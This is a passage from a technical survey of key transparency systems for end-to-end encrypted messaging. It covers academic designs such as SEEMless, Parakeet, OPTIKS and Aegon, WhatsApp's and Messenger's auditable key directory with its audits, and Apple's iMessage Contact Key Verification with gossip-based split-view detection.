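A user can also look up a label in an old version of the log. If the server has added the label since then, the answer may reveal when.

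The first two operations are mainly for ordinary users and the third is for auditors, but the definition treats everyone who colludes as one observer. For example, when Bob looks up Alice's first key, he receives proof that "Alice 1" is not in the stale tree, which shows him where it would appear. If he also reads the auditors' proofs, he can see when it is added and so learn that Alice has changed her key. To watch for the next change, he has to look her up again, and the server can limit how often he does that.

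Auditors always learn how many entries an update adds. In SEEMless they also learn how many of these are key changes, because only a change adds an entry to the stale tree. Faster updates make the count more revealing, because auditors see activity by the minute instead of by the hour. In a directory with thousands of changes a minute, auditors learn nothing about any one person from the count, but in a small directory they may learn that a single user changed a key in a particular minute.

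One remedy would be for the server to pad the tree as the simulator does, with random positions and meaningless commitments. The proof of privacy depends on nobody being able to tell these from real entries. But the server would have to store every fake entry in a log that was already growing fast.

### Storage that never shrinks

*Parakeet* (Malvai, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much storage SEEMless would need at WhatsApp's scale. The team, which included engineers from WhatsApp's owner, Meta, started from 2 billion monthly users, 660 million downloads a year and three devices per user. This gave 5.4 million new keys a day, which they roughly doubled to 10 million to account for existing users changing their keys. At that rate, SEEMless would need about 27 terabytes in its first year.

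Much of this space holds the tree's history. SEEMless assumes that the server can reconstruct its tree as it stood at any epoch, so its storage grows with the number of epochs as well as the number of keys. Parakeet records the order in which entries arrive in the tree itself, so one proof against the current root can show both that a key is in the log and when the server added it. Its storage grows only with the number of updates, and Malvai and colleagues report that this reduces storage by up to a factor of ten. Parakeet keeps SEEMless's definition of privacy.

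Even so, the log would grow forever, so Malvai and colleagues designed a way to delete obsolete keys, which they call compaction. If a server could delete entries at will, it could insert a false key, give it to Bob and remove it before Alice looked. In Parakeet, the server must first mark an entry for deletion and can remove it only later, which gives Alice's device time to check the entry and object. She doesn't have to check every epoch, but if she stays offline for the whole interval, the evidence may be gone when she returns. Auditors who follow the deletions can also tell how old the removed entries were, because they saw them added, but not whose they were.

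Parakeet also prevents split views, using a fixed group of 3f + 1 auditors, of whom at most f may be dishonest. Users accept a root only if 2f + 1 auditors have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need 4f + 2 signatures, so at least f + 1 auditors would have to sign both, and at least one of them would be honest. An honest auditor signs only one root per epoch, so users cannot accept conflicting roots. With four auditors, the system tolerates one dishonest auditor and needs three signatures. This suits a company that can find a few independent auditors but not the large pool that CONIKS assumed.

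### What a thief can do with the VRF key

All these systems depend on the server keeping its VRF key secret. Suppose someone steals the key, and an auditor has saved every update proof since the log began. The thief can compute the position of "Alice 1" and search for it in the saved proofs, which contain the position of each new entry. A match shows that Alice is registered and in which epoch she joined. The thief can then search for "Alice 2", "Alice 3" and so on until a version is missing, and learn when each one was added.

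Working through a list of names this way takes one guess for each real entry plus one failed guess per name, because the version numbers run in order. Each guess requires an elliptic-curve multiplication, which is slower than a plain hash, but the thief can make every guess offline. The thief learns who uses the service, how many keys each person has had and when each one changed. Proofs that the auditor saved years before the theft also become readable.

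The thief still cannot read what the entries contain, because each commitment includes its own long random string. The VRF key doesn't help anyone guess that string, as long as the server generates it independently of the key. The thief also cannot change the log, because the server signs its roots with a different key and each VRF input still has only one valid output.

A thief who copies the server's whole database also gets the names, values and random strings, and doesn't need to guess. In Chen and colleagues' leakage function, this theft discloses everything in the database at the time. Later updates disclose their labels but not their values, since every new commitment has a fresh random string. The labels keep leaking until the server replaces the VRF key, which may not happen for a long time if the theft goes unnoticed. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend changing the key regularly.

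### Moving a whole log to a new key

Chen and colleagues explain that changing keys by starting a new tree and leaving the old entries in place would make lookups slower with each change. The server could put one key for Alice in the third tree and another in the fifth, then show different ones to Bob and Carol. To rule this out, each lookup would need proof that the label is absent from every other tree, and each change of key would add a tree.

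Their system moves all the entries into a new tree and proves that it copied them faithfully. In the notation used earlier, the server has a secret x, a public key Y = x·B and, for each label, a point Γ = x·H(label). It picks a random number a and switches to the secret x′ = a·x, so that

Y′ = a·Y and Γ′ = a·Γ.

The server publishes the old and new points for every entry in matching pairs, and each commitment moves unchanged to its new position. It then has to prove that the same a links every pair, without revealing a or any label. One proof per entry would be expensive, so the server combines them:

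1. Hash the full list of pairs to get a random weight wᵢ for each pair.
2. Compute the sums S = Σ wᵢ·Γᵢ and S′ = Σ wᵢ·Γᵢ′.
3. Prove that S′ = a·S and Y′ = a·Y for the same a, using the kind of proof that the VRF already relies on.

If the server had moved an entry to a false position, the error would be multiplied by a weight that the server could not have known when it chose the position, so the chance of the errors cancelling out is negligible.

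The standard VRF needs two small changes for this to work. It normally hashes Γ to get the output, which would hide the relation between old and new points, so Chen and colleagues use Γ itself as the output. It also mixes the public key into H(label), so they replace the key there with a value that stays the same after the switch.

After the switch, a thief who holds x cannot compute the positions of new labels without knowing a. The thief can still use the published pairs to follow existing entries into the new tree, but learns nothing that the old key hadn't already revealed. Rotation also clears the smaller leak from absence proofs, because the old positions for missing labels no longer apply.

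Rotating the key cannot restore the privacy of past entries. Anyone who has the old key can still test names against the old proofs. The new tree also contains every old entry, so someone who steals the new key can test names against the whole history. Frequent rotation therefore only limits how long a thief can watch new entries.

The proof of privacy needs a stronger assumption than the earlier ones. The simulator must first publish random positions and later, when the thief steals the secret key, reveal a single key consistent with all of them. The usual method fails because the public key already determines the secret one. Chen and colleagues instead prove privacy in the generic group model, which assumes that an attacker can only add and multiply points and cannot exploit how a computer represents them. They found no attack on the scheme and regard the proof as evidence that it is likely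 to be secure under weaker assumptions too.

To rotate a log of n entries, the server performs about 3n multiplications on the curve and each auditor performs about 2n. With 32-byte hashes and points, the proof takes roughly 96 bytes per entry, or about 400 megabytes for 4 million entries.

### Several devices per user

The earlier academic designs mostly assumed one key per user, but people now read messages on phones, tablets and laptops. A log can easily list several keys under one name, but if the server can add a device at any time, only the user can spot a false one.

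*ELEKTRA* (Len, Chase and colleagues, 2023) has Alice's existing devices sign each change to her list of keys, a method it takes from Keybase and combines with ideas from SEEMless and rotatable sets. To add a false device, a server has to forge a signature or claim that Alice lost all her devices and reset her account. CONIKS made her choose between easy recovery and signed changes. ELEKTRA allows resets but makes them visible, so Bob's app can treat a reset as suspicious. The chain of signatures also prevents someone who steals one of Alice's devices from convincing Bob that she had different devices before the theft.

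Bob has to follow the chain to check it, so he learns more about Alice than in SEEMless. He can see how often she has added or removed devices or reset her account, though strangers and auditors cannot.

In tests on a rented cloud server, ELEKTRA added 128 keys to a directory of 64 million in about a second. Rotating the VRF key for a directory of 4 million took about 30 minutes. The work grows in proportion to the number of entries, so 64 million entries would take about eight hours on the same machine. The 6 billion keys implied by the WhatsApp estimate would take about a month, although a company of WhatsApp's size could divide the work among many machines.

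### One tree in place of two

OPTIKS, from Cornell Tech and Microsoft Research, drops both the stale tree and the markers. If Alice is on her fifth key, Bob's device receives proof that versions 1 to 5 are present and that version 6 is absent. The server cannot present version 4 as the latest, because it would have to prove that version 5 is absent. It cannot skip ahead to version 900 either, because Bob would ask for all the versions in between. Once Alice has checked her first five keys, she needs only one proof that version 6 is absent.

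The table gives Len and colleagues' counts of the proofs each design needs for a user with v versions of her key in a log with e epochs. For updates and audits, it shows the number of tree nodes when the server adds k keys to a directory of n.

| | CONIKS | SEEMless and Parakeet | OPTIKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs to look up a key | 1 | 3 | v + 1 |
| Proofs to monitor an unchanged key | e | At most v + log₂ e | 1 |
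| Nodes changed by an update | k·log₂ n | 2k·log₂ n | k·log₂ n |
| Nodes an auditor downloads | 1 | 2(k + k·log₂ n) | k + k·log₂ n |

Looking up people who change keys often now takes more work. Lookups also reveal more, since Bob sees all of Alice's keys, not just the current one. OPTIKS limits both problems by dividing time into periods of, say, a month. At the start of each period, the server builds a new tree with a new VRF key and copies in only each user's latest key. Most people will not change keys within a month, so Bob will usually need two proofs, and he never sees changes from earlier months.

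This also limits the damage from a stolen VRF key, provided the operator has destroyed the old ones. Someone who steals April's key can test names against April's tree but not against saved proofs from March. In Chen and colleagues' system, the current key covers the whole history. OPTIKS can separate the months because it publishes nothing that connects one tree to the next. However, no auditor checks the copying from the old tree to the new one, so each user's device has to confirm that her last public key in March is the same as her first in April.

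The operator can delete old trees to save space, but Alice then has to check each period before its tree is deleted. If she misses one, the server could have given out false keys in her name for the whole month without her ever finding out. Operators can keep the trees longer if they pay for the storage.

People who leave a service stop checking their keys, so a dishonest server could assign a new key to an abandoned account and impersonate its owner. OPTIKS records closed accounts in a separate tree that lasts for the life of the system, so the server cannot reopen one undetected at the start of a new month.

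With about 1 million keys, one server answered more than 4,000 lookups a second, while another processed over 1,000 updates a second. With 67 million keys, the rates fell to 2,240 lookups and about 280 updates a second, and an update took less than four seconds on average. At that rate, the server could handle 24 million updates a day, more than twice the number that Malvai and colleagues estimated for WhatsApp, though WhatsApp's directory would be about 90 times larger than the one tested. Writing to the database was the main limit on updates. For lookups, computing the VRF was a large part of the work, and keeping recent outputs in memory made the server up to nine times faster.

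All the designs after CONIKS rely on someone auditing every update. A later note by Ghosh and Chase, *Weak Consistency mode in Key Transparency*, adds a mode to OPTIKS that works without an outside auditor, with slightly weaker security.

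## WhatsApp's auditable key directory

Since 2023, WhatsApp has run a key directory based on SEEMless, with extensions from Parakeet. It covers every account and uses an open-source library called AKD, for "auditable key directory". WhatsApp's owner, Meta, explained in its announcement, *WhatsApp key transparency* (2023), that people could already confirm each other's keys by scanning a QR code or comparing a 60-digit number. But checking every pair in a group of 100 people would take 4,950 comparisons, and anyone who changed phones would have to repeat 99 of them.

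### From a new phone to a signed root

Suppose that Alice, who already has an account, sets up WhatsApp on a new phone at 10:02. The app creates a new identity key, the long-term public key that her contacts' devices use to set up encrypted chats with her, and sends it to the server. WhatsApp (2023) describes the next steps in a technical white paper:

1. The server stores the key with Alice's phone number and puts a copy in a publish queue.
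2. Every five minutes, a program called the sequencer empties the queue and combines the waiting changes into a new epoch.
3. To find the position of Alice's entry, the server applies the VRF to her phone number, the key's version number and a flag that marks the key as her latest or as an old one.
4. The sequencer produces an append-only proof for the whole batch and uploads it to public storage at Amazon.
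5. It signs the new root with a private key that no other part of WhatsApp's infrastructure can use.

The flag replaces SEEMless's second tree. When Alice gets her second key, the server adds one entry for "Alice, version 2, latest" and another for "Alice, version 1, old". Both go into the same tree, at unrelated positions.

Meta reported tens of thousands of key changes a minute in 2023. Even 10,000 a minute would be 14.4 million a day, more than the 10 million that Malvai and colleagues planned for. Each version of the tree builds on the last, so only one program can write to it, and that program could not keep up if it handled the changes one at a time. Instead, it handles them in batches, computing the hashes near the top of the tree once for each batch. Meta can adjust the interval between batches, and *Auditing Key Transparency*, a 2025 presentation by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, gives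 it as 30 seconds.

WhatsApp has configured the storage so that nobody can change or delete a proof for at least five years. The earliest proofs could therefore disappear as soon as 2028. Once they do, anyone who wants to check the directory from its beginning will need a saved copy.

The signature on the root protects against an attacker who has broken into WhatsApp's other servers and wants to answer lookups from a false tree, but WhatsApp itself could still sign two different roots for the same epoch.

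### The check on Bob's phone

Bob's phone checks Alice's key when he opens her contact information or the encryption page for their chat. It sends the server Alice's number, the key it has for her, and his own number and key. The server returns a lookup proof for each of them, with the three parts that SEEMless requires. The phone recomputes the root, checks WhatsApp's signature using a public key built into the app, and compares the keys in the directory with the ones it already had. Bob then sees one of three results:

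- **Successful:** both keys match the directory.
- **Pending:** Alice or Bob has just changed keys, and the change is still in the queue. Bob would get this result for Alice at 10:03. It does not mean that anything is wrong, and he can try again later.
- **Failed:** enough time has passed, but a key still does not match or an account is missing from the directory. The app advises Bob to compare codes with Alice manually.

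When a check fails, Bob cannot tell whether someone is attacking him or the directory has a fault. The engineers Melara spoke to had worried about the same ambiguity. WhatsApp falls back on the manual comparison, and describes the automatic check as a supplement to it. A dishonest server could also exploit the pending result by giving Bob a false key and claiming that the change is waiting in the queue. WhatsApp does not specify how long his phone should accept this claim.

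### Missing histories and deleted keys

In SEEMless, Alice's device checks every version of her key listed under her name. WhatsApp acknowledged in 2023 that its app could not yet do this. When Alice opens a contact's page, her phone looks up only her own latest key.

Suppose someone who controls the server files a false key as Alice's version 3 at 10:30 and restores her real key as version 4 at 10:45. If Bob runs his check in between, it succeeds, because the false key is in the directory. Alice's phone can detect the false key only if she opens a contact's page during those 15 minutes. Version 3 stays in the log permanently, but her phone doesn't look it up later. The lookup proof includes a version number, so an app that tracked version numbers could detect the jump from 2 to 4, but the check WhatsApp describes compares only the keys.

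WhatsApp wrote that it aimed to add history requests, and the AKD library already contained the code for them. WhatsApp appears not to have announced by late 2026 that its apps use that code.

Even a full history would have gaps, because when someone deletes an account, WhatsApp overwrites the contents of all that account's entries with a fixed value, called a tombstone. It does the same to inactive keys after a set time. The hashes remain, because removing them would break the append-only proof. Tombstones therefore don't shrink the tree, unlike Parakeet's compaction, which removes old entries to save space.

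A tombstone leaves no contents to hash, so a phone has to accept the stored hash without knowing which key produced it. The phone can still check that every entry older than a tombstone is also a tombstone, which prevents a server from erasing the false version 3 while leaving versions 1 and 2 readable. But if the server erased all three, Alice would see only that a version 3 had existed and could no longer show that its key was false.

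### The 2023 code review

In August 2023, Meta hired the security firm NCC Group to review the AKD library. Three consultants spent 20 person-days on the review. *Auditable Key Directory (AKD) Implementation Review* (Bakos Lang, Doussot and colleagues, 2023) reported one medium-severity finding, eight low-severity findings and six informational ones. By October, NCC Group had confirmed that Meta had addressed them all. The review did not cover how WhatsApp's own systems use the library.

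The medium-severity finding concerned two changes to one person's key in the same batch. The library gave both changes the same version number, and therefore the same position in the tree. It then created an empty branch, leaving the person with no valid key in the directory. Someone who reinstalled the app twice within five minutes might have triggered this, although WhatsApp's white paper describes storing all of a user's changes since the last epoch in one entry. The library now rejects a batch that contains the same label twice.

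Three of the flaws in the low-severity findings would have let a malicious server crash an app by sending a malformed proof, because the library did not check how much data it had received. Another was that two public functions checked an entry's path to the root but not its VRF proof. An app that used them by mistake would have accepted an entry in the wrong position, so a server could have filed several keys for the same person and version. Meta restricted access to these functions and added versions labelled for tests only.

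The reviewers also found that the library failed to reject the curve's zero point when hashing a label. If a label hashed to that point, the output would be predictable, because zero multiplied by any secret is zero. For the same reason, the output would not reveal the secret VRF key, although the reviewers warned that it could. The chance of a label hashing to that point is negligible, and the library now checks for it.

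Bakos Lang and colleagues also documented how WhatsApp builds its hashes. It omits the prefixes that usually distinguish leaves from branches but includes the children's positions in each parent's hash, and they found no resulting attack. The server derives the string for each commitment by hashing a secret commitment key with the entry's label, version and value, instead of generating a fresh random string. Anyone who steals that key can test guesses about the contents of every entry. Identity keys are too random to guess, so this matters less for WhatsApp than it would for a log with predictable contents.

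### What Cloudflare checks

In September 2024, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare announced that it was auditing the directory. Meunier and Galicer's *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages* describes the two services Cloudflare uses for this, one for timestamps and one for checking the tree.

For each epoch, WhatsApp sends the timestamping service the epoch number, the previous root and the new root. The service checks that the epochs are consecutive and that WhatsApp has not already used the number or the new root. It then signs the number, the new root and the time the request arrived.

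The tree-checking service downloads the append-only proof, keeps its own copy and uses the AKD library to confirm that the new tree preserves every entry in the old one. This takes much more computation, so Cloudflare does it separately to avoid delaying the signature. A new signature therefore shows that Cloudflare has seen the root, but the tree behind it could still turn out to be invalid. Cloudflare's documentation, *Key Transparency Auditor*, still describes this arrangement in 2026.

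The proofs contain hashed entries and their positions, but no names, phone numbers or keys. An auditor can still count the entries each epoch adds, as with SEEMless. Cloudflare's record starts at epoch 458,298, when WhatsApp began sharing data. Each check compares two neighbouring versions, so Cloudflare has to accept the first version without checking it.

Anyone can repeat most of this work. The library's page, *akd 0.13.0* on Docs.rs, lists a tool for checking WhatsApp's proofs on one's own computer, and Cloudflare offers another, called Plexi. But some facts depend on Cloudflare's honesty, and others only a user's phone can check:

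| Claim | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Each published version keeps all the entries in the previous one | Anyone who downloads the proofs |
| Cloudflare signed a particular root | Anyone with Cloudflare's public key |
| Cloudflare signed only one root for an epoch, and at the stated time | Outsiders have to trust Cloudflare, unless a second signed root comes to light |
| Bob received the same root as everyone else | Bob's phone, if it compares its root with the public one or checks Cloudflare's signature |
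| The key under Alice's number is hers | Alice's phone |

Cloudflare's signature is most useful against split views. If Cloudflare is honest, it signs only one root per epoch, but this helps Bob only if his phone checks for the signature. In the 2023 white paper, which predates the arrangement, the phone checks only WhatsApp's own signature. Cloudflare notes that a log's operator can pass Cloudflare's signatures on to users.

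A single auditor might also collude with WhatsApp. Unmitigated Risk's blog post *Global Consistency for AKD* proposes adding every root to a second log that devices in many places would countersign.

### WhatsApp Contacts and Messenger

WhatsApp Contacts, which stores people's contact lists in encrypted form, already depends on Cloudflare's signature. The secrets that protect the lists are in hardware security modules, specialized computers designed to keep such secrets from the company that runs them. Before handling a user's request, a module checks that the user's key is in the directory and that Cloudflare has signed the root.

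NCC Group reviewed this system too. Its report, *WhatsApp Contacts Security Assessment* (Alimi, Doussot and colleagues, 2024), describes a way around the check. Cloudflare files each log it audits under a name, called a namespace, and requires epochs to be unique only within that namespace. WhatsApp can create new namespaces so it can start again if its tree becomes corrupted. The modules accepted any namespace made up of an approved prefix and a number from 0 to 255. A malicious insider, or WhatsApp under a government order, could therefore have set up a false directory in a second namespace, obtained valid signatures from Cloudflare and used them to retrieve a user's secret.

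The reviewers recommended storing the namespace with each user's secret, so that a module could refuse any other namespace. WhatsApp decided against this because people would lose access to their secrets after a genuine restart. It relies instead on someone noticing any new namespace in Cloudflare's permanent public list. Under a draft procedure, WhatsApp would alert Cloudflare, explain the restart publicly, disable the old namespace and give the new one the next number. NCC Group marked the finding as fixed but acknowledged that the attack was still possible and that the changes only made it easier to detect.

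Meta's Messenger has had a key directory since November 2025. It also uses AKD, and Cloudflare audits it. WhatsApp records the identity key of the phone a user registered with, whereas Messenger records a key for every device a user has logged in on. In *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025), Meta reported a new epoch about every two minutes, each with hundreds of thousands of new keys, and a database that already held billions of entries. The announcement describes checks on contacts' keys in one-to-one chats, but does not mention checks on a user's own history.

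### The cost of auditing

The main technical criticism of AKD is that few people can handle the amount of data needed to audit it. *WhatsApp Key Transparency* (2024), by WhatsApp engineers Lawlor and Lewi, puts the proof for a single epoch at about 200 megabytes. With an epoch every five minutes, an auditor has to download about 58 gigabytes a day, or 21 terabytes a year. A CONIKS auditor would need about 2.5 kilobytes a day, but would check only the chain of signed roots.

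As in SEEMless, the proof grows with the number of changes. If WhatsApp handles 20,000 changes a minute, a five-minute epoch contains 100,000 changes, and a 200-megabyte proof works out at 2 kilobytes per change. Shorter epochs have smaller proofs, but they don't reduce the total size of a day's proofs, because entries in different epochs cannot share hashes.

An auditor also needs spare capacity for outages. Galicer and colleagues report that when WhatsApp's log failed to publish, updates accumulated and the proof grew to six times its usual size, more than Cloudflare had planned for. At that rate, a 200-megabyte proof would grow to 1.2 gigabytes. Cloudflare also found it hard to recreate missed signatures, because each one includes the time. Galicer and colleagues say there are so few auditors partly because of the cost of auditing at this scale, a lack of expertise and the number of competing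 designs.

The operator also has to store a lot of data. In a test reported in *DKVE* (2026), a proposal for decentralized key checking, AKD used about 6.7 kilobytes of memory for each random phone number added. At that rate, storing four versions of each key for WhatsApp's roughly 3 billion users would take 80.6 terabytes. This estimate extrapolates from the working memory of a small test program, so WhatsApp's actual database could be considerably larger or smaller.

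### Proofs small enough for a phone

*Aegon* (Hafezi, Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) presents a directory that users' own devices could audit. The team includes Lewi, from the WhatsApp presentations, and Bonneau, one of the designers of CONIKS. At 1,250 updates a second, Aegon's audit proofs are under 30 kilobytes, and checking one takes less than 65 milliseconds. The size of a proof does not depend on the number of updates in an epoch or entries in the directory.

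Hafezi and colleagues report that, for a full directory of 2³² entries (about 4.3 billion), Aegon's proofs are roughly 80,000 times smaller than AKD's and 370 times faster to check. These ratios imply AKD proofs of up to 2.4 gigabytes that take up to 24 seconds to check. Aegon's proofs would be nearly 7,000 times smaller than the 200 megabytes that WhatsApp's engineers reported in 2024. With one epoch a minute, a phone could audit the whole directory by downloading about 43 megabytes a day.

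The tested rate equals 75,000 updates a minute, which fits WhatsApp's "tens of thousands" in 2023. Messenger probably needs a higher rate, since even 200,000 keys every two minutes would be 100,000 a minute. Aegon can split a directory into parts, called shards, and spread the work across more machines.

Aegon builds on IronDict, an earlier design that uses a polynomial commitment, a short value that fixes a whole polynomial. Its maker can later prove what the polynomial equals at any chosen point. To see how this can represent a directory, take four positions, 00, 01, 10 and 11, that hold the numbers a, b, c and d. The polynomial

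f(x, y) = a(1 − x)(1 − y) + b(1 − x)y + c·x(1 − y) + d·xy

returns the right entry at each position. For example, f(1, 0) = c. If the server changes c to c′, the new polynomial is

f′(x, y) = f(x, y) + (c′ − c)·x(1 − y).

To check that nothing else has changed, an auditor can choose a random point (r, s) and ask the server to prove the values of f and f′ there. The difference f′(r, s) − f(r, s) should equal (c′ − c)·r(1 − s). If the server has also changed another entry, this equation will almost certainly fail, because two different polynomials of this kind agree at only a tiny fraction of points when the modulus is a very large prime. One comparison therefore checks the whole directory, whatever its size. This simple version shows the auditor which entry changed, and a private directory has to hide that too.

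In many of these schemes, adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the polynomials. A server can then update its commitment by adding a commitment to the changes, without processing the unchanged entries. IronDict still required proofs about the whole directory in every epoch. Aegon eliminates them, so the server's work depends only on the number of current updates, and a new epoch takes under a minute, about 500 times faster than with IronDict. Aegon also saves proofs so that the server can discard old copies of the directory. Lookups and other operations are about as efficient as in AKD.

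Hafezi and colleagues also claim that Aegon offers stronger privacy than AKD. The length of an AKD proof reveals roughly how many entries an epoch added, whereas an Aegon proof is the same size however many were added. According to Microsoft's page for a talk on IronDict, that earlier design inherits zero-knowledge from its commitment scheme, so a proof reveals nothing beyond the fact it proves.

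If phones could check Aegon's proofs themselves, users would no longer need Cloudflare to confirm that the directory is append-only. They would still have to compare roots to detect a split view, and Alice's phone would still have to check her history for false keys.

*Whom do you trust?* (Pusch, Ford and colleagues, 2025) describes PRISM, a system that runs the directory's update program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a proof that the program ran correctly. A third-party data network makes the updates available, and every user's app checks the whole directory automatically. Pusch and colleagues report that this approach performs substantially better than proof systems custom-built for the task. PRISM can also prove that key changes followed the service's own rules, whereas AKD's auditors check only the structure of the tree. A service could, for example, require the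 old key to sign each new one, as under CONIKS's strict setting.

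## Apple's iMessage Contact Key Verification

In October 2023, six months after WhatsApp, Apple announced key transparency for iMessage. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* describes a system in which users' phones check that the log only grows, a check WhatsApp leaves to outside parties. The feature, Contact Key Verification, had reached the public by mid-December, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How you can now verify iMessage contacts* (2023). Users have to switch it on.

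Apple divides the work between two services. A directory gives out public keys, and a transparency service keeps the log against which phones check them. The log lists changes in order, and the service builds a prefix tree from it, which Apple calls a map. Each phone number or email address has one position in the map:

position = SHA-256(VRF(phone number or email address)).

The VRF hides the identifier, and the outer hash gives every position the same length. The map follows CONIKS. If its entries also stay in place when their contents change, Bob could detect changes to a neighbouring entry from his proofs, but this reveals little in a directory of Apple's size.

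### A signed promise to log the key

Suppose Alice signs in on a new phone at 10:02 and Bob writes to her at 10:03. Apple's service usually adds changes to the map within minutes, so Alice's new key may not be there yet. In WhatsApp, Bob's check would come back as "pending". Apple's service instead issues a Signed Mutation Timestamp, a signed promise to make the change, much like a temporary binding in CONIKS. Bob's phone can rely on the promise at once, and it later checks that the key reached the map within 48 hours. Certificate Transparency logs issue similar promises, but Apple notes that those are checked remotely, not on the user's device.

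The promise lets people use new keys immediately, but it can delay the detection of a false one. A dishonest service could give Bob a false key for Alice, along with a signed promise to add it to the map, and then never add it. Alice's devices would find nothing wrong in the map, and Bob's phone could not detect the broken promise until the 48 hours were up. Bob would then have the signed promise as evidence against the service, but an attacker might already have read two days of messages.

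### Comparing the log with a private record

Alice's devices share an account key, which one of them generates and stores in iCloud Keychain, Apple's end-to-end encrypted store for passwords and keys. Each device signs its own iMessage key with the account key. An attacker who controls the directory would therefore also have to replace the account key to add a false device to her account.

Her devices also keep an encrypted record of her phone numbers, email addresses and devices. Apple stores this record on its servers but cannot read or change it. Every so often, each device asks the directory for Alice's entry, checks the answer against the log, and compares both with the encrypted record. If the log contains a device that the record doesn't, Alice gets a warning. Because the check doesn't rely on Alice remembering when she last bought a phone, it avoids many of the false alarms that worried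 the engineers Melara spoke to. Apple required warnings to be "rare and accurate".

iMessage has a simpler protection too. According to Apple's *iMessage security overview*, all of a user's devices display an alert when someone adds a device to the account. This does not help if the directory gives a false key only to Bob, which is the case the log is meant to cover.

In the check WhatsApp described in 2023, Alice's phone looks up her own key only when she opens a contact's page. Apple's devices check automatically, but Apple does not say how often, or whether they examine changes made since the last check. If they look only at the current entry, they could miss a false key that the service added and removed between checks.

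Alice receives a warning about Bob's keys only if both of them have turned the feature on. An attacker could try to suppress the warning by falsely reporting to her phone that Bob has the feature off. Apple therefore records Bob's setting in the log, and his devices compare it with their private record. This presumably discloses to his contacts' phones whether he uses the feature.

### Gossip inside messages

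These checks do not rule out a split view. To detect one, phones exchange roots, a practice known as gossip:

1. Alice's phone stores the root of the latest version of the log it has checked.
2. In a small percentage of her messages, it puts this root in the encrypted part, which Apple's servers normally cannot read.
3. The recipient's phone decrypts the message and checks that the root is consistent with its own copy of the log. If the two phones have seen different versions, this takes an append-only proof from one to the other.
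4. If the phones are on different branches, no such proof exists.

Apple does not give the percentage of messages that carry a root. If it were 1 in 100, the chance of 100 messages crossing between branches without one would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 500 messages it would be under 1%. An operator therefore could not keep two people on different branches for long if they wrote to each other regularly. Most people are connected through chains of contacts, so the operator would have few ways to split users into groups that rarely message each other.

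This argument assumes that the roots arrive unchanged, but the purpose of a split view is to hand out false keys, and whoever has done that can rewrite the encrypted part of a message. Brorsson, Pagnin and colleagues, in *Consistency-or-Die*, point out that Apple could use this to defeat its own gossip. Apple would put Bob alone on one branch, give him false keys for all his contacts, and give all of them false keys for him. Its servers could then decrypt each message to or from Bob, swap the root for one from the recipient's branch, encrypt the message again and pass it on. Bob would see his true key on his branch, and his contacts would all agree on theirs. The attack could continue indefinitely as long as Apple only added to each branch.

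To read one conversation, the operator would have to intercept every conversation that crosses the boundary. For someone with 300 contacts, that means 300 conversations. Software could do this easily, but a single root that got through unaltered could expose the attack. A closed group that rarely writes to outsiders would be easier to isolate, and if two groups never exchange messages, the operator doesn't need to intercept anything.

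Apple's manual check can prevent this interception. Alice and Bob compare short codes, and each phone then stores an encrypted hash of the other's account key. Because the account key also signs the keys of future devices, the check remains valid when either of them buys a new phone. The operator can no longer substitute keys between them without causing an error, so the roots they send each other arrive intact. It could still block messages, but it can't see which ones contain a root, so it would have to block them all. One verified contact on the other branch could be enough to expose a split. Gossip therefore protects people much better if some of them compare codes, although key transparency was supposed to make that unnecessary.

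Gossip can also be slow. Brorsson and colleagues cite an analysis of Certificate Transparency by Oxford, Parker and Ryan, in which everyone gossiped. After 20 rounds the latest root had reached all users, but the chance of detecting a split view was only 40%.

### Consistency-or-Die: a random committee of phones

Brorsson and colleagues propose replacing gossip with a new committee of users in every epoch. Each phone has its own VRF key and applies it to a random number that all the phones share. If the output falls below a threshold, the phone is on the committee. It signs the root it received and sends the signature to the operator, along with a VRF proof that it is on the committee. Until then nobody else knows who the members are, so an attacker cannot target them in advance.

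Every phone then downloads the signatures and accepts the root only if at least k committee members have signed it. If there are too few signatures, or if any valid signature is for a different root, the phone permanently stops taking part, hence the "die" in the name.

The value of k has to make a split view fail without rejecting an honest operator. Suppose there are H honest and M malicious active users, and each joins the committee with probability p. An honest operator can expect about p·H signatures from the honest users. A dishonest operator does best by dividing those users in half, and the malicious ones can sign both roots. Each root then gets about p·(M + H/2) signatures. A suitable k has to lie between the two figures, which is possible only if

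M + H/2 < H, or M < H/2.

Malicious users must therefore make up less than a third of active users. The thesis *Realizing Consistency-or-Die*, from Chalmers University of Technology, also finds that the protocol cannot efficiently handle more than a third.

As M approaches this limit, the two figures get closer together, so the committee has to grow to keep chance variation from making them hard to tell apart. Brorsson and colleagues calculated k for a billion users, a fifth of whom are offline. The table shows their results for a failure probability of about 1 in 2⁸⁰. The times are calculated from their tests on an iPhone 12, which took 2 milliseconds to check each signature and its VRF proof.

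| Honest users | Malicious users | Signatures needed (k) | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1% | 944 | 1.9 seconds |
| 75% | 5% | 1,306 | 2.6 seconds |
| 70% | 10% | 2,152 | 4.3 seconds |
| 65% | 15% | 4,260 | 8.5 seconds |
| 60% | 20% | 12,584 | 25 seconds |

Brorsson and colleagues consider even the last case practical with one-minute epochs, because the phone finishes before the next epoch begins. But the phone would spend about 40% of its time checking signatures. At 64 bytes per signature and 80 per proof, it would also download about 2.6 gigabytes a day. Daily epochs would make both the checking time and the download negligible, but a split view could go unnoticed for a day.

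The harder problem is fake accounts. The protocol assumes one key per user, but it takes its list of users from the operator's directory, which a dishonest operator could fill with accounts it controls. Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026), in *Fortress*, object that the design needs an outside identity provider to vouch for users, which brings back a trusted third party. Brorsson and colleagues also favour publishing the list of users, so that people can be more confident that most users are honest. They argue that membership is effectively public anyway, because anyone can look up a key. CONIKS and its successors were carefully designed to avoid publishing such a list.

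### Fortress: help from friends

Kucherenko and colleagues show that no system can rule out undetected split views if users communicate only through the operator and sometimes lose their keys. When Alice loses all her devices and starts again, the operator can give her contacts a false key for her and give her false keys for them. She can't detect this because she has no earlier data to compare the keys with. Each time she loses all her devices, she therefore needs to communicate at least once outside the operator's channels, such as by meeting a friend and scanning a QR code.

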